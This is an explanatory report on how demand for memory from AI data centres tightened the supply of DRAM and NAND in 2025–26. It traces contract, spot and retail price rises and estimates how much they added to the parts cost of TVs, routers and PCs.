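# How AI demand for memory chips raised consumer electronics prices in early 2026

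## Memory chips and why AI orders left fewer for consumer devices

Memory chips became scarce worldwide in the second half of 2025. Companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) wanted more of them than the industry could make, and sellers of phones, personal computers, televisions, routers and game consoles had to compete for the rest. These device makers paid sharply higher prices, and during the winter of 2025–26 they began to charge their own customers more. Most of the causes were decisions that a handful of chipmakers and their largest customers made between the slump of 2022 and the last weeks of 2025.

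### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a device's working memory. It holds open apps and documents while the processor uses them, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Phones, PCs, televisions, routers and consoles contain DRAM, and so do servers, the computers that fill data centres. DRAM comes in several types. DDR5 is the current standard for PCs and servers, DDR4 is the older standard that many consumer products still use, and LPDDR is a low-power type for phones.

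NAND flash keeps its contents without power. Phones use it to store photos and apps, and PCs and data centres use it in solid-state drives (SSDs).

Chipmakers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking several layers of DRAM, which gives faster connections and higher transfer rates, as Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil* explained in late 2025. AI processors, such as Nvidia's, need that speed, but phones, televisions and ordinary PCs do not contain HBM.

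Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The market-research firm TrendForce put Samsung's share of DRAM revenue at 39.4% and SK Hynix's at 24.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, published that November. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies is a growing rival, and Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond are much smaller. All three leading companies also make HBM and NAND flash, though Japan's Kioxia is the second-largest NAND producer. Phone makers and AI companies therefore compete for production capacity at the same few factories.

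### What a wafer of HBM costs in ordinary memory

Chipmakers build memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into chips. The number of wafers a factory can process in a month is roughly fixed in the short run, so its output depends on how many bits of memory each wafer holds. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), dated 17 December, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra gave HBM a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that a given quantity of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as the same quantity of DDR5. He added that the ratio rises with each new generation of HBM. By June 2026 Micron's figure was "more than three times", according to a summary by S&P Global (2026). Both figures come from Micron, so the second updates the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

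In a simple example, a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month, all of them ordinary DRAM. Each wafer holds three units of memory as ordinary DRAM but only one as HBM. The factory then moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for ordinary DRAM | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| Wafers for HBM | 0 | 10,000 | |
| Units of ordinary DRAM | 300,000 | 270,000 | −10% |
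| Units of HBM | 0 | 10,000 | |
| Total units of memory | 300,000 | 280,000 | −6.7% |

The factory now makes 30,000 fewer units of ordinary memory and 10,000 more units of HBM. In general, if it moves a share *s* of its wafers to HBM and the trade ratio is *r*, ordinary DRAM output falls by *s* and total output falls by *s* × (1 − 1/*r*). Moving 10% of wafers at a ratio of four would reduce total output by 7.5%.

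The table understates the problem in one respect, because AI customers need a certain amount of memory, however many wafers it takes. Suppose they wanted HBM equal to a tenth of the factory's original output, or 30,000 units. The factory would have to switch 30,000 wafers to HBM, and its output of ordinary DRAM would fall by 30%.

In another respect the table overstates the effect, because real factories increase their output over time. Micron expected the whole industry to ship about 20% more bits of both DRAM and NAND in 2026 than in 2025. Consumer devices could still end up with less memory if demand from data centres grew faster than output. In a made-up example, data centres take 40 of every 100 bits in one year and want 60% more the next, while total output grows by 20%. They then take 64 bits out of 120, which leaves 56 for everyone else, down from 60.

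Micron's accounts show something like this happening. In the quarter that ended in late November 2025, its unit for phones and PCs shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 13% because prices had risen. Its cloud unit shipped more. Mehrotra told investors that Micron could not meet demand in any market segment, which suggests that the fall in phone and PC shipments was not due to weaker demand. The pattern was still there almost a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, from October 2026, reported that the client business, which supplies PCs, was the only Micron unit to ship less memory that quarter.

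### The shortage was in ordinary chips

Phones and PCs ran short of ordinary DRAM and NAND flash. People often write that these devices ran short of HBM, but they contain none. HBM was only one of the things that displaced the chips they use.

Servers also added to the demand for memory. An AI server has HBM next to its AI processors, but it also needs a lot of ordinary DRAM, as do the more traditional servers around it. In its September *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron raised its forecast for growth in server numbers that year from mid-single digits to about 10%, and by December it expected growth in the high teens. Data centres had also begun to use the low-power DRAM that phones depend on. Micron was offering a module that would let one rack of servers hold more than 50 terabytes of it, as much as about 4,000 flagship phones with 12 gigabytes each.

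When supply ran short, chipmakers served AI server customers first. Kim Jae-june, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, said on an October 2025 earnings call that the industry was giving AI servers priority, and that this raised concerns about shortages for phones and PCs. Nikkei Asia quoted Simon Woo, an analyst at BofA Securities, who expected the largest electronics companies to pay more but still get their chips. He thought small manufacturers might not get enough.

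NAND flash needs its own explanation, because HBM contains none. Here the pressure came first from data-centre drives. Running a trained AI model for users, which engineers call inference, takes far more storage than training the model does, according to Wallace Gou, president of Silicon Motion, a company that designs controller chips for NAND. Claire Wen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Nikkei Asia that cloud companies' demand for SSDs jumped in late August and early September 2025 and upset a market that had been roughly in balance. Wen expected the gap between supply and demand to exceed 10% in 2026, against less than 2% in 2025. NAND later lost factory space as well. On its mid-2026 earnings call, which the brokerage site Moomoo republished, Micron described an industry that was turning cleanrooms over from NAND to DRAM, partly because of HBM's growing appetite for wafers.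 (A cleanroom is the dust-free hall in which chips are made.)

AI was only partly responsible for the shortage of DDR4, an older type of memory. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, a December 2025 investigation based on interviews with almost 40 people, describes how chipmakers wound down production. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one type of DDR4 in 2025. Micron said in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4 and the matching phone memory within six to nine months, and ChangXin ended most of its own production. One motive was the higher profit on AI memory. Another was competition from ChangXin, which had made cheap DRAM less attractive to the Korean companies. But demand for older chips continued, because traditional data centres and PCs were due for replacement just then and smartphones sold better than expected. Samsung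 extended production after all, but by then DDR4 was so scarce that it cost more than the newer DDR5 on the open market.

So "AI demand" is a fair name for the main cause, though it covers a good deal of bad timing too.

### Why the factories could not catch up

High prices normally increase supply, and in the memory business they have often led to a glut, but this time supply was slow to respond. A memory-chip executive told Reuters that a new plant takes at least two years to build. The new factories that Samsung and SK Hynix were planning for conventional chips would not open until 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho plant in mid-2027, which was earlier than it had previously planned. It expected a second Idaho plant to be running by the end of 2028 and a New York site to begin supplying chips in 2030.

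Micron blamed long construction times, a lack of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electrical power. It also said that for decades chipmakers had raised output without new buildings by fitting more bits onto each wafer, but that each step has become harder and now yields a smaller gain, so more of the growth has to come from new cleanrooms. Oleg Zendel, a research fellow at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age in early 2026 that "AI-grade memory" had "cannibalised" consumer memory on existing production lines. He said factories could in principle make more, but not quickly enough for a sudden shift in demand.

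Chipmakers were also reluctant to expand because they had built too much during the pandemic and suffered for it afterwards. The executive who spoke to Reuters described a fear that new plants would stand idle if the AI surge passed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay came from physical limits and how much from caution, and the companies had good reason to emphasize the physical limits. Micron did raise its planned investment for the 2026 financial year, but only from $18 billion to about $20 billion.

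Chipmakers had an incentive to turn HBM lines back to conventional DRAM once conventional DRAM became so expensive. 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese account of Micron's earnings call of 30 September 2026, reported that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 were narrowing the gap in profit margin between HBM and conventional DRAM, so conventional DRAM must have been more profitable. But Micron had settled price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, so it had little freedom to switch during the year. Micron expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

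### From the slump to the last weeks of 2025

The shortage followed a glut. During the pandemic, people bought computers for working at home, device makers stocked up on parts, and chipmakers expanded. When sales fell back, device makers drew on their stocks and memory prices collapsed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut production in 2022 and 2023 to stop prices falling. Nanya lost money for more than ten quarters in a row. The slump also left some bitterness. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that PC makers "didn't show any mercy" when chips were plentiful, and that chipmakers now felt no need to favour them.

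OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the slump, and the rush to build AI data centres followed. For a time the chipmakers' leftover stocks hid the change. TrendForce's estimates, which Reuters cited, show how fast that cushion went:

| Date | Average stocks held by DRAM suppliers |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 13–17 weeks |
| July 2025 | 3–8 weeks |
| October 2025 | 2–4 weeks |

A supplier with fifteen weeks of chips in stock can meet a surge in orders and adjust production later, but a supplier with three weeks of stock has to take chips from one customer to supply another. Micron reported larger DRAM stocks, somewhat below 120 days' worth in late 2025, but company accounts normally include unfinished wafers, and TrendForce was probably counting chips ready for sale.

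Most of the fall in stocks shown in this table had already happened by 1 October 2025, when OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres.

#### Did OpenAI buy 40% of the world's DRAM?

OpenAI (2025) wrote that two Korean companies planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", but nobody has announced a purchase of that size. A wafer start is one wafer entering production. The statement included no price, delivery date or commitment to buy. Reuters later described the figure as a requirement of "up to" 900,000 wafers a month by 2029.

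The well-known 40% figure compares that number with world output. Tom's Hardware calculated in October 2025 that 900,000 wafers a month might represent around 40% of all DRAM production, which implies a world total of about 2.25 million. That total seems to be for 2025, in which case the calculation compares demand planned for 2029 with output four years earlier. If the industry grows in that time, OpenAI's share would be smaller than 40% even if it took every wafer. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what OpenAI hoped to use.

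Some accounts also got the product wrong. Nikkei Asia described the deal as 900,000 wafers of HBM, but OpenAI's statement refers to DRAM, and Digitimes reported at the time that the letter covered both DRAM and HBM. The confusion may come from a size comparison by SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, who said the quantity was about double the world's current monthly production of HBM.

A year later, OpenAI had still not placed an order. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, called the agreements preliminary and the 900,000 figure a production target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met executives of Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea at the end of October 2026, but TechRadar noted that the trip ended without any announcement of a memory deal. The two companies had already secured supply agreements worth $950 billion with Nvidia and Broadcom in July 2026,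 according to AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips*.

OpenAI may still have used a lot of memory. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was getting its Nvidia systems through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Those companies' purchases therefore included memory that OpenAI used, and adding the Stargate figure to them risks counting some demand twice.

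The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* argued in 2026 that a letter of intent was enough to cause a shortage because it changed what chipmakers expected, and that Micron's retreat from the consumer market showed how seriously the industry took the plan. The first claim is plausible, since an announcement on that scale gives every other buyer a reason to order early and sellers a reason to hold out for higher prices. But the argument lacks direct evidence, and it doesn't explain why stocks were already falling and cloud companies were already buying up SSDs in the months before October.

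#### Open-ended orders and the end of Crucial

Other large orders that October got less publicity. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to ask for a larger allocation. The sources are anonymous, and an open-ended request doesn't show how much memory a company will use, especially when nervous buyers place the same order with several suppliers. But SK Hynix said publicly that month that it had sold all its chips for 2026, so device makers without a contract were seeking memory that it had already promised to other customers.

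On 3 December 2025, Micron said that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory to the public for 29 years (Micron, 2025). Sumit Sadana, its chief business officer, said that AI data centres had caused a surge in demand and that Micron wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

Micron's Crucial brand sold memory modules and SSDs to people who build or upgrade their own computers. Micron kept shipping Crucial products to shops until the end of February 2026, and it went on selling chips to phone and PC manufacturers. Later accounts sometimes wrongly date the decision to close Crucial to January 2026, or say that Micron stopped supplying consumer products altogether.

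## How far chip prices rose, by contract and in shops

Memory chips have three main prices, and in 2026 they sometimes moved in opposite directions. Phone and PC makers mostly pay a contract price, which they negotiate with a chipmaker, usually for one quarter at a time. Buyers that need chips at once, or are too small to get a contract, pay traders the spot price. People who upgrade their own PCs pay a shop price for a memory kit, which is one or more sticks with the chips already mounted. The contract price matters most for finished devices and is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

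### How the trackers get their figures

Chipmakers and their customers settle contract prices in private. Many of the public figures come from TrendForce, which surveys the industry and reports the average quarterly change as a range, such as 55–60%. Its price service, DRAMeXchange, also publishes monthly average contract prices in dollars for a few benchmark chips. One of these, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs, cost $27.50 in October 2026, compared with $2.90 when the series began in June 2016, according to the Chinese news report *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (财联社, 2026).

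Spot prices move much faster than contract prices, following what traders ask and bid that week. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*, which relayed a TrendForce report from spring 2026, described DDR5 sellers repeatedly raising their quotes while buyers with urgent orders raised their bids. Trading in DDR4 was sluggish that same week. On 27 November 2026, the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on the spot market, about 55% more than October's contract price, according to DRAMeXchange data reported by 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

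Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, reports a blended price, an average across the kinds of DRAM that chipmakers sell. It reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said prices had once been 20 to 30 cents. At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, server memory cost about $1 per gigabit. A blended price can also rise when expensive products make up a larger share of sales, even if no single chip's price goes up.

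### Contract prices from late 2025 to late 2026

The table shows TrendForce's figures for the change in contract prices from one quarter to the next. DRAM here means conventional DRAM, without HBM.

| Quarter | DRAM, forecast | DRAM, final | NAND, forecast | NAND, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, raised to 18–23%, then 45–50% | 45–50% | 5–10% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, raised to 90–95% | 93–98% | 33–38%, raised to 55–60% | about 60% |
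| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | 70–75% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% (estimate) | 10–15% | – |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | 15–20%, cut to 8–13% | – |

TrendForce published the two final DRAM figures well after the quarters ended, in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) at the end of February and *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) at the beginning of June. The NAND figures are less reliable. The 5–10% for late 2025 is a September forecast from TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* (2025). The 60% for early 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*, and may only be TrendForce's February forecast, rounded. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) printed the third-quarter NAND estimate as "18~13%", a misprint for either 8–13% or 13–18%.

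TrendForce's reports on the second quarter gave no final contract price, but their revenue figures allow a rough check. DRAM makers' revenue rose 59.5% while their shipments grew only modestly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. That fits the forecast price rise of 58–63%. Revenue at the five largest NAND brands rose 77%, which TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) also attributes mainly to higher prices.

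Quarterly rises compound, so adding them up gives the wrong answer. The five DRAM figures add up to a rise of between 219% and 244%. The correct method is to multiply, taking the final figure where there is one:

- low end: 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10 ≈ 5.5
- high end: 1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 × 1.15 ≈ 6.6

On these numbers, conventional DRAM cost 5.5 to 6.6 times as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Only the increases through the first quarter of 2026 are final, and they put the price at 2.8 to 3.0 times its starting level. The same method puts NAND at 3.1 to 3.6 times its price in the fourth quarter of 2025.

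The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures that TechRadar took from Fortune. The later price is 5.5 times the earlier one, which is within the chain's range of 5.0 to 5.7 times from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, although the dates don't line up exactly.

Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), a Korean summary of reporting by Japan's Nikkei, gave a lower figure, putting DRAM at more than double its price at the end of 2025. Compounding the quarterly increases from the fourth quarter of 2025 gives 3.8 to 4.4 times that quarter's average. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting point, because the price at the end of December was already above the quarter's average.

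### The forecast for early 2026 was far too low

On 5 January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise 55–60% that quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce raised the forecast to 90–95%. For a chip that cost $10 in late 2025, the January forecast implied a price of about $16 and the February forecast more than $19. The actual increase was slightly higher than the February forecast.

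TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) attributed the change partly to PC shipments, which had exceeded expectations in the last quarter of 2025. Even the largest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks. TrendForce now expected PC memory prices to more than double in the first quarter of 2026. It also raised its forecast for the increase in server memory prices from a little over 60% to about 90%, as cloud companies in North America and China competed for annual contracts. It expected phone memory prices to rise by about 90% too.

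The January number was wrong partly because many contracts were still unsettled. Most American phone brands had begun settling theirs late in 2025, but Chinese phone makers still had to finish their contracts for the previous quarter, and TrendForce didn't expect much progress on their new ones until the end of February. Second-quarter talks were also slow. In mid-May, SK Hynix had still given phone makers only preliminary quotes, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Samsung seemed to want one large increase, while SK Hynix preferred smaller steps. A January news story that gives 55–60% as the rise in memory prices is therefore quoting a forecast made while talks were still under way.

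TrendForce had made the same kind of error a quarter earlier. It first forecast that DRAM prices would rise 8–13% in late 2025. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23% at the end of October. A month later it was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

By the summer, forecasts were no longer all wrong in the same direction. In July, Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported that chipmakers had signalled increases of around 30% for the third quarter. TrendForce forecast 13–18% in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), reasoning that PC and phone makers could not afford much more. Its October estimate was the same. Barclays gave higher figures for some products, with contract prices up 20%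 for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4 over three months, according to TechRadar. But the 30% that chipmakers first asked for seems to have been a starting point for negotiation.

### What shoppers paid for memory kits

On Amazon, the price of one 64GB Crucial kit rose from $145 to $790 in six months, or 5.4 times the original price. A single listing is weak evidence because a seller with the last few units can set almost any price.

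A broader survey from September 2026 found increases of a similar size. For the hardware site Gamers Nexus, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, averaged the prices of samples of product listings and compared them with a year before:

| Product | Rise in a year | Multiple of the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 64GB DDR5 kit | $240 to $1,300–1,400 | 5.4–5.8 |
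| 32GB DDR5 kit | 363% | 4.6 |
| 32GB DDR4 kit | 294% | 3.9 |
| 2TB SSD, older SATA connection | 183% | 2.8 |
| 2TB SSD, faster NVMe connection | 137% | 2.4 |

DRAM contract prices rose to between 5.0 and 5.7 times their old level over roughly the same year, so DDR5 kits rose about as much as the chips inside them. A memory stick is little more than chips on a small circuit board, so few other costs soften the increase. SSD prices rose less because NAND rose less than DRAM and a drive also contains a controller. TrendForce noted in July that companies selling retail storage, such as USB drives and memory cards, could not pass on all of their higher costs. The survey covers asking prices and has no information on how many kits sold at those prices.

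By August 2026, a computer shop in Hong Kong had pinned news articles about the shortage beside its price list to explain the prices to confused customers, according to an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

#### The dip in spring 2026

Shop prices did not rise steadily. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* reported that DDR5 kits became cheaper in the United States and China in March 2026. At the end of that month, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by another 58–63%.

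Contract prices could rise while shop prices dipped in March because different buyers set them. Cloud companies were still accepting increases, and other contract customers had to match them to keep their allocations. Shoppers can wait, and if enough of them do, a retailer or trader with kits in stock has to cut the price, whatever the next delivery will cost. That is a likely explanation for the dip, though the evidence is thin. The discounts were brief, and they did not mean that device makers' costs were falling. By September the average 32GB DDR5 kit cost more than four times as much as a year earlier.

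### What a particular device maker paid

Trackers report averages, and the price an individual device maker paid could differ widely from them. In the last quarter of 2025, conventional DRAM contract prices rose by 45–50%, but Samsung's average selling price for all its DRAM rose by about 40%, SK Hynix's by around 25% and Micron's by about 17%. SK Hynix sold more HBM, whose price moved less, and Micron's customers had locked in lower prices before the steepest increases. TechInsights warned in its *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) that outcomes "vary meaningfully based on contract timing and structure".

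PC makers probably paid more per gigabit than the average buyer. At $48, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip costs $3 per gigabit, well above Counterpoint's blended $1.90. The two figures come from different firms and cover different products, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Long-term agreements made the averages harder to interpret as the year went on. Burke and colleagues described agreements of three to five years between chipmakers and their largest customers. Samsung planned to commit 60–70% of its capacity to such agreements. By December, agreements with a price ceiling covered nearly half of the DRAM that customers were buying, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Since July, TrendForce had expected price increases for server memory to fall mainly on customers without such an agreement and on extra orders from customers with one.

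In a hypothetical example, half of all buyers have a price ceiling and pay the same as last quarter, while the average price rises by 12%. If both halves started from the same price, the buyers without a ceiling must be paying 24% more. A price tracker would report a 12% rise, although no buyer's price rose by that amount.

In November 2026 a Korean newspaper reported that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM agreement starting in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If they sign it, Apple's memory costs could diverge from published contract prices, and no one outside the two companies would know by how much. The published prices are good evidence that memory became several times more expensive for the industry as a whole, but they can't establish what a manufacturer paid for the memory in a particular phone.

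### Where prices stood in November 2026

DRAM prices were still rising in November, but more slowly. TrendForce kept its forecast of a 10–15% rise for the quarter, and Evertiq attributed the slowdown to the price ceilings and to PC and phone makers nearing the limit of what they could absorb. Chipmakers proposed increases of 15–20% during the autumn talks, but some customers had begun to refuse, and 财联社 reported that buyers' resistance had held up large orders. Edaily reported that some Chinese companies were putting off purchases. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported in mid-November that spot-market sellers were cutting prices to clear their stock, especially of DDR4, while buyers waited for further falls.

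*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources still expected the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This seems to conflict with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments would grow, but the sources may have meant only the supply left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

NAND prices were closer to a turning point. Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers said prices could no longer rise after about 18 months of increases. The benchmark NAND contract price fell in November for the first time in 23 months. That benchmark covers an older type of chip used in memory cards and USB sticks, and Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributed the fall to customers switching to other kinds of NAND. TrendForce still expected overall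 NAND prices to rise in the fourth quarter, though it had cut its forecast to 8–13%.

Forecasts for 2027 also differ between DRAM and NAND. On 18 November TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes, which compounds to 8–31% over the year. Less than two weeks earlier, TechRadar noted, TrendForce had expected DRAM price increases to accelerate in early 2027, so the forecast was not settled. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around the middle of the year. TrendForce expected NAND prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter, and prices for all types of NAND to be falling from the second. Chinese cloud companies had cut their SSD orders for 2027, and chipmakers were likely to produce 25–30% more NAND.

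The chipmakers predicted a long shortage. Samsung's finance chief said in the summer that it would probably deepen in 2027 and last through 2028. SK Hynix said in October that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM up to 2029, but it was counting volumes still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. Both companies were then trying to persuade customers to sign long contracts, which customers are more likely to do if they expect years of scarcity. TrendForce took a less one-sided view in its August *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), which expected the large new factories to push contract prices down once they opened. But in November it forecast no fall in DRAM prices in any quarter of 2027. If it is right, DRAM will end that year at about six to nine times its price in the summer of 2025.

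## What dearer memory added to the cost of making each device

The effect of dearer memory on the cost of making a device depended on how much of that cost was memory to begin with and how far the price of that type of memory rose. Both varied widely. Memory is a small part of what a television costs to build, so even a fivefold rise in memory prices increases the total by a much smaller proportion. By early 2026, the shortage had added roughly 4% to the cost of a TV's parts and more than 20% to the cost of a cheap router's parts.

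### How analysts estimate the cost of parts

The bill of materials, or BOM, is the total cost of the parts in one device. Manufacturers keep theirs secret, so research firms take devices apart, identify the components and estimate the price of each. Counterpoint Research runs a teardown service and also tracks memory prices, so it can update its estimates each quarter without opening another phone. These estimates often describe a typical product rather than a specific model on the market. For premium phones, Counterpoint's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) assumes 16GB of DRAM, 512GB of storage, a top processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek, a high-resolution OLED screen and three good cameras.

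A bill of materials (BOM) leaves out assembly, shipping, software, advertising, warranty repairs and the profits of the maker and the shop, so a rise in parts costs may not raise the retail price by the same percentage. Suppose a $900 laptop contains $540 of parts, and the cost of those parts rises by 20%, or $108. If the maker and the shop pass on only that $108, the laptop costs $1,008, which is 12% more. If they both keep the same percentage margin, it costs $1,080, which is 20% more. Predictions about laptop prices often depend on which of these the analyst assumed.

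Estimates based on current prices also ignore chips that the maker bought earlier. Asus co-chief executive Samson Hu told investors in late 2025 that the company had about four months of memory in stock, Nikkei Asia reported. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* noted that stocks of finished laptops and cheap memory were protecting PC makers' profits for the time being. If memory quadruples in price but half of a maker's chips come from old stock, its average cost per chip is only 2.5 times what it was. That protection lasts a few months, and by September 2026 TrendForce (2026) was describing notebook makers' cheaper stock as depleted.

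### From a share to a cost increase

If memory makes up a share *s* of parts cost, and its price is multiplied by *m*, then:

new parts cost = old parts cost × [1 + *s*(*m* − 1)]

For example, if memory is 10% of the cost and its price triples, parts cost rises by 0.10 × 2, or 20%.

Companies and analysts more often report memory's share before and after the increase. If the share rises from *s* to *s′* and nothing else changes, then:

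new parts cost = old parts cost × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s′*)

This works because the other parts still cost the same amount. They were 1 − *s* of the old total and are 1 − *s′* of the new one. In the example, memory's share goes from 10% to 25%, and 0.90 / 0.75 is again 1.2, a 20% rise in total cost. Subtracting the old share from the new one would give only 15%, which is too low.

The same two shares also show how far the price of memory must have risen:

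*m* = *s′*(1 − *s*) / [*s*(1 − *s′*)]

Reports published in early 2026 showed memory taking up a larger share of the cost of a device's parts. For televisions, TrendForce's *Surging Memory, Panel, and Precious Metal Prices Weigh on TV Brand Profitability* (2026) put DRAM at 2.5–3% of parts cost before the surge and 6–7% by late January. For low- to mid-priced routers, Counterpoint Research's *600% Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos’ Broadband Router, Set-Top Box Supply* (2026) put memory's share at about 3% in February 2025 and more than 20% a year later.

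HP is the only manufacturer here that published shares from before and after the price rise for its own products. Its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said that memory and storage had made up 15–18% of its PC parts cost and would be about 35% for the year. Engadget's *HP says RAM now accounts for more than a third* attributes the whole 35% to RAM, but the Parkhill quote in the article includes storage. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* models a mainstream notebook that sold for $900 in early 2025. In the model, DRAM and the solid-state drive go from about 15% of the notebook's parts cost to over 30% in the first quarter of 2026. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast a much smaller increase, with memory peaking at 23% of a PC's parts cost, up from 16% in 2025.

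The formulas give these results:

| Device | Share before | Share after | Rise in parts cost | Implied memory price, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVs (DRAM only) | 2.5–3% | 6–7% | 3–5% | 2.1–2.9 |
| Routers | about 3% | over 20% | about 21% or more | about 8 or more |
| HP's PCs | 15–18% | about 35% | 26–31% | 2.5–3.1 |
| $900 notebook, TrendForce | about 15% | over 30% | about 21% or more | about 2.4 or more |
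| PCs, Gartner | 16% | 23% | 9% | 1.6 |

TVs are the least affected because they contain little memory and a large screen. A smart TV typically has between 1GB and 8GB of RAM, according to Axios' *The AI boom could make TVs more expensive*, while TrendForce put the display panel at 40–50% of manufacturing cost. A 4% increase would add $12 to the cost of a set with $300 of parts.

Counterpoint listed set-top boxes, which connect a television to a cable or internet service, among the most affected products, but didn't give memory's share of their cost. They use the same class of consumer memory as routers, so the first formula gives a rough estimate. If memory becomes seven times as expensive, each percentage point of its original share adds 6% to the cost of building the box. The increase would be 18% if memory was originally 3% of the cost, and 30% if it was 5%.

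### Testing the shares against memory prices

The last column of the table gives an implied price, which readers can check against the price that trackers measure separately. If the two are far apart, either the shares are wrong or something else changed.

The router figures are roughly consistent. Counterpoint's tracker showed memory prices for broadband products rising almost sevenfold in nine months, compared with an implied rise of about eightfold over a year. The gap may come partly from the three months the tracker figure leaves out and partly from rounding. If memory started at 3.5% of the total, a sevenfold price rise would take it to just over 20%. Both figures come from Counterpoint, however, so their agreement shows that its estimates are consistent with each other but does not independently confirm them.

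The TV figures don't fit nearly as well. TrendForce reported that the contract price of the DDR4 memory common in 4K TVs had more than quadrupled in a year, which should have raised DRAM's share to at least 9–11%, not 6–7%. Rising panel prices would hold down memory's share, but the other parts would have had to become about 60% more expensive to explain the whole difference. A better explanation is that TV makers were still using some memory bought at the old price. A maker that took half of its memory from that stock would have paid about 2.5 times the old price on average, which is in the middle of the range implied by the change in DRAM's share. If so, the 4% rise was only the first part of the increase, and a maker paying the full January price for every chip faced a rise of about 8%.

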